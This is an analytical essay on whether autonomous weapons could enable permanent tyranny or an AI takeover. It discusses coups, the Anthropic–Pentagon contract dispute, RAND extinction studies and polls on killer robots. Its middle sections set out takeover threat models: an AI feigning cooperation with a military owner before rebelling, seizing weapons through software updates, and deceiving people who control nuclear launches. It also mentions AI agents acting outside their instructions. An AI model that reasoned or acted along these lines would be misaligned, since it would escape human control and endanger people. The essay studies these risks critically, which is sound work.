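Repression involves arrests, searches and prisons as well as killing. Aguirre notes that non-lethal autonomous weapons could make it too easy and cheap for authoritarian governments to subdue their people. A treaty that covered only lethal weapons would not restrict them. Piloted drones would also help a ruler, but a large force would depend on thousands of pilots who might refuse orders.

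### The people whom machines still need

Robot forces would still need many people to keep them working. In the early 2010s, the US Air Force needed about 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. Small attack drones need far fewer, but people still have to make the batteries and chips, run the power stations and repair what breaks.

These people could refuse as well. In March 1920 right-wing soldiers seized Berlin, and the German army's commanders would not fight them. The elected government called a general strike. About 12 million people stopped work, civil servants ignored the new rulers' orders, and the coup failed within five days.

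A ruler with robot soldiers could threaten strikers more credibly than the plotters of 1920, whose troops might have refused to shoot large numbers of workers. A mechanic who refuses an order is also in a weaker position than a soldier who refuses one, because the mechanic is unarmed. But an angry mechanic can do careless or deliberately bad work that is hard to detect.

A ruler with robot soldiers would therefore still depend on factory and repair workers, unless machines did most of the economy's work. Amodei assumes something close to this, since he imagines AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that designs better weapons and speeds up their manufacture. With such AI, a ruler might not need the public's labour or taxes at all, which would remove a much larger check than soldiers' refusal. That danger would come from the automation of work in general, of which weapons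 would be only one part.

### Splits among the rulers

Popular revolt is not the main threat to dictators. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. The last column of the table is a rough judgement about robot forces, which Svolik did not discuss.

| How the leader fell | Leaders | Would obedient machines prevent it? |
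|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | Only if no insider could take control of them |
| Popular uprising | 32 | Often |
| Public pressure for democracy | 30 | Often |
| Assassination | 20 | Sometimes |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | Only if they were stronger than the invader's forces |

Machines would help a dictator most against uprisings and public pressure, which account for about a fifth of the cases. Their effect on coups is harder to predict. With no human army, nobody could lead soldiers against the dictator. But a security chief or engineer who gained control of the command system would control the whole army without having to win over any soldiers. Davidson and colleagues' argument that AI makes coups easier applies to coups against dictators too.

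Most of these coups replaced one authoritarian ruler with another, so they don't show that tyranny itself is fragile. For humanity's future, it matters more whether some later ruler loosens the system, as Gorbachev did. Suppose each ruler lasts 20 years and each successor has a 5% chance of giving up the system. Over 1,000 years there would be 50 successors, and the tyranny would have an 8% chance of surviving them all. For it to have an even chance, each successor's chance of giving up the system would have to be about 1.4%. The calculation is probably too hopeful, because a regime that has survived for centuries has presumably become good at choosing successors, but it shows how thoroughly a regime would have to suppress change.

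A reformer could inherit an army of robot soldiers, so a permanent tyranny would also need something to carry out the founder's wishes after the founder dies. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman suggested in 2022 that AI as capable as people could do this. Unlike human officials, it could store an exact copy of its instructions, check itself against that copy and keep enforcing them for millions of years. This is the best available explanation of why nobody would ever recover, but it applies to AI that can govern, which is far more capable than a drone that picks its own targets.

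### From one country to the world

A tyranny in one country, however secure, leaves most of humanity outside it. Its neighbours may shelter exiles and broadcast news across the border, and its people can see from life abroad that they could live differently. Caplan thought such comparisons had helped undermine totalitarian regimes, and that a world government would be especially dangerous because its people would have no other country to compare it with.

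To rule the world by force, a tyrant would have to defeat or intimidate every other nuclear-armed state. Amodei doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold against a country with far better AI. Such a country might find and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or hack the satellites that detect launches, though he admits that these things may not be feasible. The last section's arithmetic about mobile missile launchers suggests that disarming a large nuclear power would be extremely hard, and a single surviving submarine could still destroy many cities. A failed attempt could also start a nuclear war.

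Amodei also suggests that surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over a country, with no clear moment to threaten a nuclear response. That is possible, but drone armies would play little part in it.

He thinks the world could also split into rival blocs, each with powerful AI and each repressing its own people, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. No bloc would have to conquer another, so nuclear weapons would not prevent this outcome. But every major power would have to become a tyranny and stay one. If each of five blocs independently had a 50% chance of doing so (an invented figure), the chance for all five would be about 3%. The true figure would be higher because their chances would not be independent. They would all have access to the same technology, and governments copy one another. Rival blocs would also have reasons to stir up revolts in one another's territory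 and, unlike the citizens, they would have powerful AI to help them.

Amodei gives a more convincing reply to the hope that defences will improve. He accepts that drones can fight drones, but argues that only a side with comparable AI could keep up. Each generation of AI can also help to build the next, so the leader might pull further ahead. If that happened, the lead in AI would be the decisive advantage, and the drones would be one result of it.

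### Ways to keep a check

Engineers could build robots that refuse unlawful orders, such as an order to arrest members of parliament. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to set and enforce rules against misuse, and to test their systems for hidden loyalties. One objection to relying on robots that refuse unlawful orders is that a ruler who controls the legislature can make almost any order lawful, and one who controls software updates can delete the rule that makes the robots refuse. Also, in many coups two people claim to be the rightful leader, and the robots would have to choose which one to obey.

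Aguirre also points out that a weapon that can disobey its user might become uncontrollable, but one that can't disobey "removes an existing barrier to unconscionable military acts". This dilemma is less severe if the machine refuses only a short list of actions against its own country's citizens and does nothing when in doubt. A police force can often accept such hesitation, although an army in battle can't.

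Another proposal is to spread control over several bodies. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one hidden loyalty could not affect them all. Amodei thinks branches of government other than the executive may need to provide direct oversight. For example, a legislature or court might have to approve any use of armed robots inside the country. Extra approvals would slow a military response, though this matters much less if they are required only for domestic use. A more serious problem is that one party can come to control all the bodies that are supposed to check one another.

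Governments could also keep people in the armed forces. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) warn that weapons which replace "boots on the ground" threaten representative government unless safeguards prevent tyrannical use or sabotage. They recommend a significant human presence on the battlefield and independent monitors in command centres. Keeping soldiers on the battlefield would expose them to dangers that machines could face instead, and a country fighting a robot army would be under pressure to drop the requirement. Monitors might see an abuse but be unable to stop it.

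Amodei's first priority is to deny China advanced chips while democracies use AI to stay ahead. He concedes that this strengthens governments that could use the same tools against their own people. The company he runs sells AI to the American military and competes with Chinese firms, so he has a commercial interest in this policy.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A few weeks after that essay appeared, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, tested whether a supplier can limit how its AI is used. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. The department had used Anthropic's model Claude under terms that prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In the autumn of 2025 it asked the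 company to allow all lawful uses. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include a clause permitting them.

Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called its concerns understandable, but said the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use a law on essential production to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

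Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) objected that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that without proper oversight such weapons could not be trusted to show the judgement of professional troops. He did not call for a ban on them, because he thought they "may prove critical for our national defense", and he offered to help make them more reliable. He did not mention drone armies or coups, so the public dispute was about a narrower question than his essay.

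President Trump answered the next day that decisions about how the military fights belong to "YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF", and ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. According to an appeals court order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses prompted the designation.

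The courts then disagreed about the penalties. On 27 August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government under a different law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the view that continued use of Claude posed a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it probably would.

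Even if Anthropic won completely, it would have little control over how the military uses AI. The California court said the department was free to choose another supplier. It also found that Anthropic's restrictions existed only in its contract. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used Claude, so it might never have known about a violation.

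There is also a good argument against giving companies such control. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, says a supplier can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". It wants accountable officials to decide the terms of war. Amodei's essay partly supports this argument by listing AI companies among the groups that might misuse AI to gain power.

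But a promise to use AI only lawfully is no stricter than the law, and when the dispute began no federal statute banned fully autonomous weapons. A 2023 Pentagon directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department can rewrite its own directives. Letting the department set its own limits may be acceptable for a foreign war, but it offers little protection against a president who wants to use robot forces at home, because the department answers to the president.

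## The case that weapons matter as tools of an AI beyond human control

In the fourth proposed route, an AI system pursues goals that nobody meant it to have, people can't switch it off, and it uses autonomous weapons to kill them or make them obey. No person is in charge, whereas a tyrant with robot soldiers could make mistakes and would eventually die.

In this account, the danger starts with the AI, and the weapons matter because it would need less ability to overpower humanity if it could use them. Without them, a hostile AI would have to design and build its own weapons, or persuade many people to fight for it. If armies had already built millions of networked weapons that choose their own targets, the AI could try to take command of those instead.

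### Making a hard task easier

Turchin writes that a standing robot army lowers the "computational complexity of omnicide", meaning the amount of planning needed to kill everyone. The weapons' own software would already handle the difficult parts, such as flying, recognising people and aiming, so the hostile program could be a simple loop that finds a human, kills them and repeats. Turchin concludes that a computer virus might be enough and that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would not be needed.

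The loop leaves out most of the work, such as recharging batteries and carrying drones across oceans. A drone that explodes can run the loop only once. An AI that seized every drone in the world would have no more than the armies had, which is far too few to kill everyone.

Turchin has a better argument about AI that is only somewhat more capable than people. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on superintelligence, suggested that it could create its own military technology once it had worked out how proteins fold. Turchin replied that a "mild" superintelligence might not have time for this and would use existing military hardware. AI has since become very good at predicting protein shapes, and no such weapons have followed, which suggests that he was right to doubt that this route would be quick.

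### Why an AI might seek military power

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger give a reason why an AI that could seize an army might want to. They start from a 2008 argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that AI systems with very different goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. Turchin and Denkenberger add military power to the list. They argue that if an AI's goals have no limits in space or time, those goals will sooner or later conflict with what others want. Its opponents would include governments, rival research teams, other AIs and its own owners, who might switch it off.

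They expect the AI's methods to depend on how advanced it is. An early AI would be short of time and prefer "simpler and more brutal" solutions, such as provoking a nuclear war or turning existing robots against people. A more advanced one could probably take over the world without killing anyone. If they are right, ready-made weapons would be most useful to an AI of middling ability.

How little time the AI has depends on how close its rivals are. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that if 1,000 teams each succeeded at a random moment in the same year, the first two would be about eight hours apart. But they acknowledge that most AI teams were not trying to build general AI, which can do any intellectual task a person can. With five serious teams, the average gap would be two months, and an AI with that much of a lead would have less need to hurry.

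They also argue that early rebellion would be a poor strategy. An AI that turned on its owners at the start would have to fight them as well as everyone else, while one that worked with a military owner would have that owner's protection and resources. It could help its owner win and then rebel. By then a government would have put it in charge of weapons, so it would not have to break into them.

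Turchin and Denkenberger go too far when they call military AI almost inevitable in any AI takeover, since they say themselves that an advanced AI might win by much subtler means. Their argument also applies only to an AI that pursues its goals without limit. An AI that had modest goals or cared about staying within the law would have much less reason to seek an army.

Large stocks of easily seized weapons could affect what an AI chooses to do, as well as what it is able to do. Turchin and Denkenberger quote a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which rational agents trade as long as they gain more from trade than from force. Even a selfish AI might therefore prefer to cooperate, but such weapons would make force more rewarding.

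### RAND's study of extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025, is the most systematic attempt to work out whether an AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who wrote it with Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, describes their approach in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. Then they tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count a global catastrophe that left survivors.

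They examined three methods: nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet.

For nuclear war, they considered three ways an AI could cause a launch. A government might give it a role in the decision, it might deceive the people who decide, or it might gain control without permission. They thought the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. They found "no plausible way" for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

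They took disease more seriously. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But they thought a combination of pathogens could probably be deadlier. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves, which the AI would have to reach in some other way. They could not rule out extinction by this route or tell whether it was likely.

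The third method was the only one that clearly threatened their hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the study at length, reports that the researchers called this "a true extinction threat" but were unsure what an AI would contribute to it. An AI would also find it very hard to hide such a quantity, which Vermeer compares to the world's annual plastic production.

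Vermeer and coauthors concluded that none of these extinctions could happen by accident. Someone or something would have to intend it and then overcome large obstacles. Vermeer also advises against halting AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits. That advice depends on how one weighs those benefits against a small chance of extinction, which the study's calculations can't determine.

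#### What the study implies about autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons were not among the three methods, but the authors mention robots when discussing disease. They write that an AI would need either human helpers or "generally capable robotics" to act in the physical world, and they describe an AI using drones to spread a virus. They object that once enough people had died, the power stations and data centres the AI depended on would almost certainly shut down.

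The study lists four things an AI would need to cause extinction by any of these methods. It does not cover stocks of autonomous weapons, so the second column of the table is an inference from the rest of the evidence.

| What the AI would need | Would existing autonomous weapons help? |
|---|---|
| The aim of causing extinction | No, though they might make force look more attractive |
| Control of key physical systems | Yes, if it could take command of them |
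| The ability to persuade or deceive people | Partly, since it would need fewer human helpers |
| The ability to keep going without people | Very little, since weapons can't run power stations or make chips |

Weapons could help most with the hardest part of the disease scenario, which is reaching people who have isolated themselves. The authors accept that a capable attacker might combine several methods, such as releasing a less deadly pathogen and then launching nuclear strikes on the surviving population centres. Drones would be better suited than nuclear weapons to finding small, scattered groups. But by the time this search began, most of the people who charge, repair and supply drones would have died.

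The fourth requirement also makes it unlikely that an AI would start by killing as many people as possible. Until machines could run the whole economy, the AI would need people alive and working. A nuclear war would be a disaster for the AI too, because it would destroy the power grid and chip factories. Autonomous weapons can threaten people without destroying buildings, so the AI would find them more useful for controlling people than for wiping them out.

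### Control first, killing later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to draw public attention to such dangers, made a similar point in its reply to RAND, arguing that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the Netherlands' nine million inhabitants, and the country surrendered. The group argued that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any method, however slow.

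If the whole world surrendered at the Dutch rate, a takeover would require about a million deaths. Even at the higher of the earlier price estimates, the drones for that attack would cost 5 billion dollars, and armies could easily own that many within a few years. The strongest objection to direct killing by drones is that nobody could build enough of them, and it therefore applies much less to a takeover.

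But the Dutch case makes surrender look too easy. The German army had already overrun much of the country, and it could then govern through soldiers, police and Dutch officials. The Dutch also expected to survive the occupation. People might fight much harder against an AI that they thought would eventually kill them all. Britain lost about 40,000 civilians in the Blitz, more than six times as large a share of its population as the Dutch lost, and did not surrender. The Dutch surrender also gave Germany only one country, whereas an AI would need nearly all countries to surrender, including those with nuclear weapons.

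The group also complained that RAND had no reason to assume an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods, and that its researchers were trying to predict the plans of something much cleverer than they were. A reader who commented on the reply countered that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, so critics should begin by naming a method that RAND had missed. The reader also accused the group of changing the question from extinction to loss of control, which would not make it any easier to kill everyone with nuclear weapons.

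The group answered that anyone with complete control over a population can do what they like with it, including ordering some people to kill others. Past genocides needed little technology, and an AI that never lost control could take as long as it needed.

The reader was right that RAND had set out to answer a narrower question, and the group did not show that RAND's answer was wrong. But a permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition even if the AI never killed another person. A study of extinction alone can't show that such a takeover is unlikely. The reader also thought RAND had been too cautious about robots, because drones might already be good enough for an advanced AI to spread disease with them.

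### Could an AI take command of the weapons?

Bogosian, who later argued with Aguirre about drone attacks and nuclear war, answered this worry in a 2017 article defending autonomous weapons. He argued that a machine able to replace a soldier would have to understand the rules of war and its own duties, and he expected it to be as suspicious of strange and apparently unlawful orders as a human soldier. Simpler weapons would be easier to fool, he wrote, but armies protect their equipment better than most civilian companies do, and hackers could already do great damage to power plants or crewed aircraft. Bogosian had served in the artillery and was starting work on a research proposal for the US Army, but said that this did not affect the argument.

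The comparison with soldiers is weak because an enemy has to win over soldiers one at a time, while a single software update can change every weapon of the same type at once. A weapon's checks for suspicious orders are also part of its software, so an attacker who could rewrite the software could remove them. And if a government had put the hostile AI in command, as Turchin and Denkenberger imagine, the AI's orders would come through the normal channels and might not look suspicious.

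*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns of this kind of shared weakness in civilian robots, including driverless cars, delivery drones and household robots. The paper appeared four months after the extinction study and shares two of its authors. It says that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". A hostile state, or an AI that nobody controlled, might exploit a flaw that many of these machines had in common. In one of the paper's examples, hijacked vehicles and drones attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which handle a third of American container traffic.

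Vermeer and colleagues explicitly exclude robots that a state builds for war, so their paper is only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons. It also suggests that a weapons treaty would not remove the danger, because an AI could use machines that nobody designed to kill. Military weapons would be deadlier, but civilian robots might be far more numerous and less secure. Vermeer and colleagues recommend building robots for specialised jobs, setting minimum security standards and banning the riskiest combinations of abilities. They expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings.

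#### The Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND has also run exercises on a crisis of this kind. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four, in which a total of 50 participants played senior American officials advising the president. Some had held such posts themselves. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents had spread around the world and begun to take over factories, and their motives were unknown.

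The participants' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If an AI had done it, they wanted China's help to stop it from spreading. They thought doing both would be very hard, so a wrong guess in the first week could ruin the response to the real threat.

Participants also thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down dangerous machines selectively. Nobody had a list of the most vulnerable ones, private companies operated many of them, and some came from abroad. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second half. They wanted better defences for critical infrastructure and a plan made in advance, and some suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines.

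The organisers wrote the AI's success into the story, so the exercises can't show how likely such an attack is or whether an AI could carry it out. They are better evidence about the defenders. Experienced officials, given a week's warning in the story, did not think they had the means to regain control.

#### What an AI would get today

An AI that took over the software of today's small attack drones would gain little. Most of them need a pilot, and many trail a fibre-optic cable. People also have to unpack and charge them, fit the explosives and carry them close to the front. The AI would therefore need thousands of human helpers, whom it would have to deceive, pay or threaten.

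This would change if armies automated storage, transport and launching as well as the choice of targets. A network of machines that could keep drones charged, armed and in position without people would be far more useful to a hostile AI than a larger stockpile of drones. Remote software updates and a single command system would make the network easier to seize.

### When the weapons would make a difference

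Bogosian also gave the main reason to think the weapons hardly matter. A very advanced AI could gain power through persuasion, hacking, biotechnology or robots of its own design, and perhaps by means nobody has thought of, so taking autonomous weapons away from it would do little to stop it. A weak AI would probably fail even with the weapons. It might launch a deadly attack, but people would cut off its power, destroy the drones or wait for the batteries to run out.

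Existing weapons would be decisive only for an AI between those two levels, capable enough to win with them but not without them. Nobody knows how wide that range is. It might be narrow, because the skills needed to seize an army and keep it supplied, such as deception and long-term planning, would also let an AI win without one. But even a very capable AI couldn't build a million drones overnight. If it had to build its own factories first, people would have months or years to notice, whereas with existing weapons it could act in days.

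The faster AI progresses, the less time the world spends in that range. Suppose, using an invented figure, that there is a 1% chance each year that a hostile AI escapes control. The chance of this happening while the weapons would be decisive is nearly 10% if AI takes ten years to pass through the range, and 1% if it takes one year. Less advanced systems, including free models that anyone can copy, would still exist after that, but their opponents could by then use stronger AI for defence.

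#### Turchin's condition

Turchin's 1% estimate for extinction by drone swarms assumes that superintelligent AI arrives several years after small drones can steer themselves as well as a self-driving car. If the AI came sooner, the world would face a much more powerful technology before anyone had built enough drones to cause extinction.

That condition looks less likely to hold than it did in 2018. The software he described has arrived only in part, since drones that can search a building for people are still expensive. Meanwhile, general AI may be close. Vermeer and colleagues report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected it before 2030, though researchers in surveys expected it later. One expert surveyed by Imagining the Digital Future expected AI to surpass people at everything in about five years. If each of the five conditions had a 40% chance, which gives Turchin's 1%, lowering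 this one to 10% would reduce the total to about 0.25%.

Faster AI progress makes extinction by drones alone less likely, but it makes an uncontrolled AI a more urgent problem. It also tends to make autonomous weapons a smaller part of that problem, because a powerful AI would arrive while there were still few of them and would soon no longer need them. Slow progress would give armies decades to build huge automated forces, with which a moderately capable AI could do far more harm. AI capability and weapon stocks could also grow together if governments used better AI to build weapons faster and gave it command of them to keep up with rivals.

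#### How close such an AI is

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), judged that the AI systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. Axios also notes recent cases in which AI agents took harmful actions on their own. Because these cases show that systems sometimes act outside their instructions, they are a reason not to give them weapons, but they don't show that any system could seize an army and keep control of it. Models have also become considerably more capable since the safety report appeared, so its judgement may not hold for long.

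Estimates of the overall danger vary widely. Axios reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, has put the chance of catastrophe from AI at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, thinks it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Amodei has said 10% to 25%, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped to make modern AI possible, has said 10% to 20%. Hinton added that anyone who gives such a figure is "just making a wild guess". Some of these people mean extinction, and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control.

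None of the figures measures how much of the danger comes from autonomous weapons. Even if Hinton's were right, the weapons' share would depend on how many of those catastrophes involved an AI that needed them to win. If it were one in twenty, which is again only a guess, autonomous weapons would account for 0.5 to 1 percentage point of the risk. That would be at least five times Ord's estimate for nuclear war, but nearly all of it would depend on people first building a hostile AI and losing control of it.

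## What the public understands about each threat, and what persuades

Warnings that compare autonomous weapons with nuclear weapons assume that people already know how nuclear war could endanger humanity. People fear nuclear war, but few say they know much about the soot or famine it could cause. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 Americans could pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55%, ahead of climate change (34%), pandemics (26%) and robots or AI (16%), but respondents could choose it without having heard of soot or famine.

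### Awareness of nuclear winter

For *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, Ingram (2023) surveyed 3,000 people online, half in Britain and half in the United States. Half of each group rated how much they had seen or heard about nuclear winter, from "never heard of it" to "know a lot". In Britain, 5.4% claimed a good understanding from the debates of the 1980s, 3.2% from recent media and 1.6% from recent research. The American figures were 9.1%, 7.5% and 5.2%.

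These figures count only people who thought they knew a lot, so they probably understate how many have a rough idea. Ingram also asked how many people would die from blast, radiation and starvation in a war between the United States and Russia. That question better tests whether people know that famine could be the main cause of death, but the published report doesn't include the answers.

The same half of the sample then looked for one minute at two infographics about nuclear winter. Everyone read a fictional news story in which Russia exploded three Hiroshima-sized weapons over Ukraine, and said how they wanted their government to respond. Among Americans, 21.1% of those who had not seen the infographics supported a nuclear strike on Russia, compared with 17.5% of those who had. In Britain the figures were 20.9% and 18.0%.

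Ingram describes the results as statistically significant, but on a standard test of these counts, only the two countries' combined fall reaches the usual 95% level. The report emphasises much larger falls among supporters of the governing parties, from 24.6% to 15.8% for Democrats and from 33.3% to 22.3% for British Conservatives. But the number of Democrats in favour fell by 30, more than the total American decline, so support among other Americans must have risen slightly. The infographics also showed how many people the bombs would kill directly, so it isn't clear that famine changed anyone's mind.

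The experiment is still encouraging for anyone who wants to explain a mechanism, because it suggests that even one minute can have a small effect. It didn't test whether the effect lasted.

### Fear of radiation

Many people probably think of radiation first. In research that the psychologist Paul Slovic summarised in 1987, college students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays 7th, but the students ranked them 17th and the league members 22nd. Slovic found that the public's ratings depended heavily on whether a danger seemed dreadful, uncontrollable and unfamiliar, while the experts mostly went by expected deaths.

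The measured long-term effects of radiation are smaller than many people expect. Researchers have followed about 86,600 survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki since 1950. By 2003 nearly 11,000 of them had died of solid cancers, and radiation had caused roughly 500 of those deaths. It caused fewer deaths from leukaemia, and researchers have found no clear increase in inherited disease among survivors' children. The study leaves out everyone who died before 1950, including those whom radiation killed within weeks of the bombings.

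Fear of radiation can also do harm. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, more than 2,000 people in the prefecture died from causes linked to the disaster's aftermath, many of them elderly evacuees. The UN's scientific committee on radiation has found no documented harm to residents' health from the radiation. Some evacuation was sensible, but moving frail patients in a hurry was dangerous.

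People may be right to fear nuclear war but wrong about how it would kill most of its victims. Someone who expects fallout to kill everyone on Earth might stop worrying after learning how quickly it decays, without having heard about the famine that could follow.

People can feel strongly about a weapon without an accurate idea of what it does. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) asked 1,046 Americans to judge hypothetical military strikes that differed in weapon, chance of success and expected civilian deaths. None of the strikes used autonomous weapons. Civilian deaths mattered most, but when the other features were equal, people preferred cyberattacks and conventional strikes, then cluster munitions, then chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, in that order. They often chose a less effective or deadlier strike to avoid a weapon they disliked.

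### Polls on autonomous weapons

The figure campaigners quote most often comes from a poll by Ipsos, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots paid for. *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Ipsos, 2021) reports that 61% of 20,505 adults in 28 countries opposed using such weapons and 21% supported it. Human Rights Watch, a founding member of the campaign, puts opposition at 62% in *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021).

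Views differed widely between countries in the previous round. Opposition to autonomous weapons reached 78% in Turkey and 74% in South Korea, while half of Indians were in favour (Ipsos, *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose ...*, 2019). Among opponents in that round, 66% thought machines should not be allowed to kill, and 54% worried that the weapons would be unaccountable (Amnesty International, 2019).

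Newer American polls have other sponsors. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports a Gallup survey made with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in AI. Morning Consult conducted its *Flash Survey* (2026) for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank generally friendly to the technology industry. The *National Tracking Poll* (2026) comes from ARI, an advocacy group that wants more regulation of AI. Quinnipiac University ran its own poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

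| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 28 countries | Use of lethal autonomous weapons | 61% oppose, 21% support |
| Vigers and Lall | The US developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons | 48% oppose, 39% support |
| Vigers and Lall | The same, if other nations develop them first | 32% oppose, 53% support |
| Morning Consult | A human should always make the final decision before lethal force | 79% agree |
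| Morning Consult | What to do about AI-controlled weapons | 21% develop and deploy, 49% research only, 13% no research |
| ARI | Requiring a human operator's approval before an AI-powered system kills | 72% support |
| ARI | Ever letting AI weapons decide to kill on their own | 57% against, 29% for |
| Quinnipiac University | The military using AI to select targets | 51% oppose, 36% support |

The wording of the questions explains the results better than the sponsors' preferences do. The think tank friendly to industry found the highest support for human control. In ARI's poll, the same people were 15 points more likely to support a rule requiring human approval than to reject killing without it, although the two positions are nearly the same. The second question may have confused some of them, because it called for a yes or no but offered answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

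Public opinion shifts most when a survey mentions rivals. In the Gallup survey, opponents led by 9 points, but supporters led by 21 when respondents were asked to assume that other countries had the weapons first. Many governments already assume this about their rivals, so answers to the second question may better show what people would accept in practice.

A gentler description also makes autonomous weapons more acceptable to the public. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. Ipsos did the fieldwork, as it had for the campaign's polls. The most extreme use was a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". People in every country rated it the least appropriate of the six, but its average rating fell below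 the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale only in Britain, at 3.89. A defensive system that attacks enemy units sounds much less alarming than a "killer robot", and many people probably pictured something like a warship's missile defences.

### How firm the opposition is

Public opinion matters partly because the Martens Clause, a principle in the laws of war, appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty applies. Campaigners cite polls as evidence of what that conscience forbids.

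The political scientist Charli Carpenter found in 2013 that about 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz later repeated a version of the question and found 48% opposed and 38% in favour. Support rose among respondents who were told that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. He concluded that it was too early to say the weapons violated the public conscience.

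In *How not to measure the public conscience*, Carpenter (2016) objected that leading questions can produce almost any answer, and that Horowitz had tested only arguments in favour of the weapons. Opposition would presumably have risen if he had described robots slaughtering civilians. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) replied that he had tested favourable arguments because Carpenter had already shown that most people started out opposed. He added that most people know little about the subject, so their views will depend on how politicians and campaigners present it.

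Carpenter's neutral question better measures what people think now. But a treaty has to withstand years of argument from governments that want the weapons, and Horowitz's experiment is more useful for judging whether it could.

Later experiments suggest that accuracy is the argument most likely to change people's minds. *Algorithmic Aversion* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka) asked 999 Americans to choose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one for a UN-approved operation against insurgents. Most were initially averse to the autonomous drone, but opinion moved rapidly in its favour if it was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target. Telling people that military commanders would be responsible for mistakes had no clear effect, and evidence that concern for human dignity increased opposition was limited. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* (Rosendorf,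 Smetana and colleagues) found that information about targeting errors had similar effects in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China.

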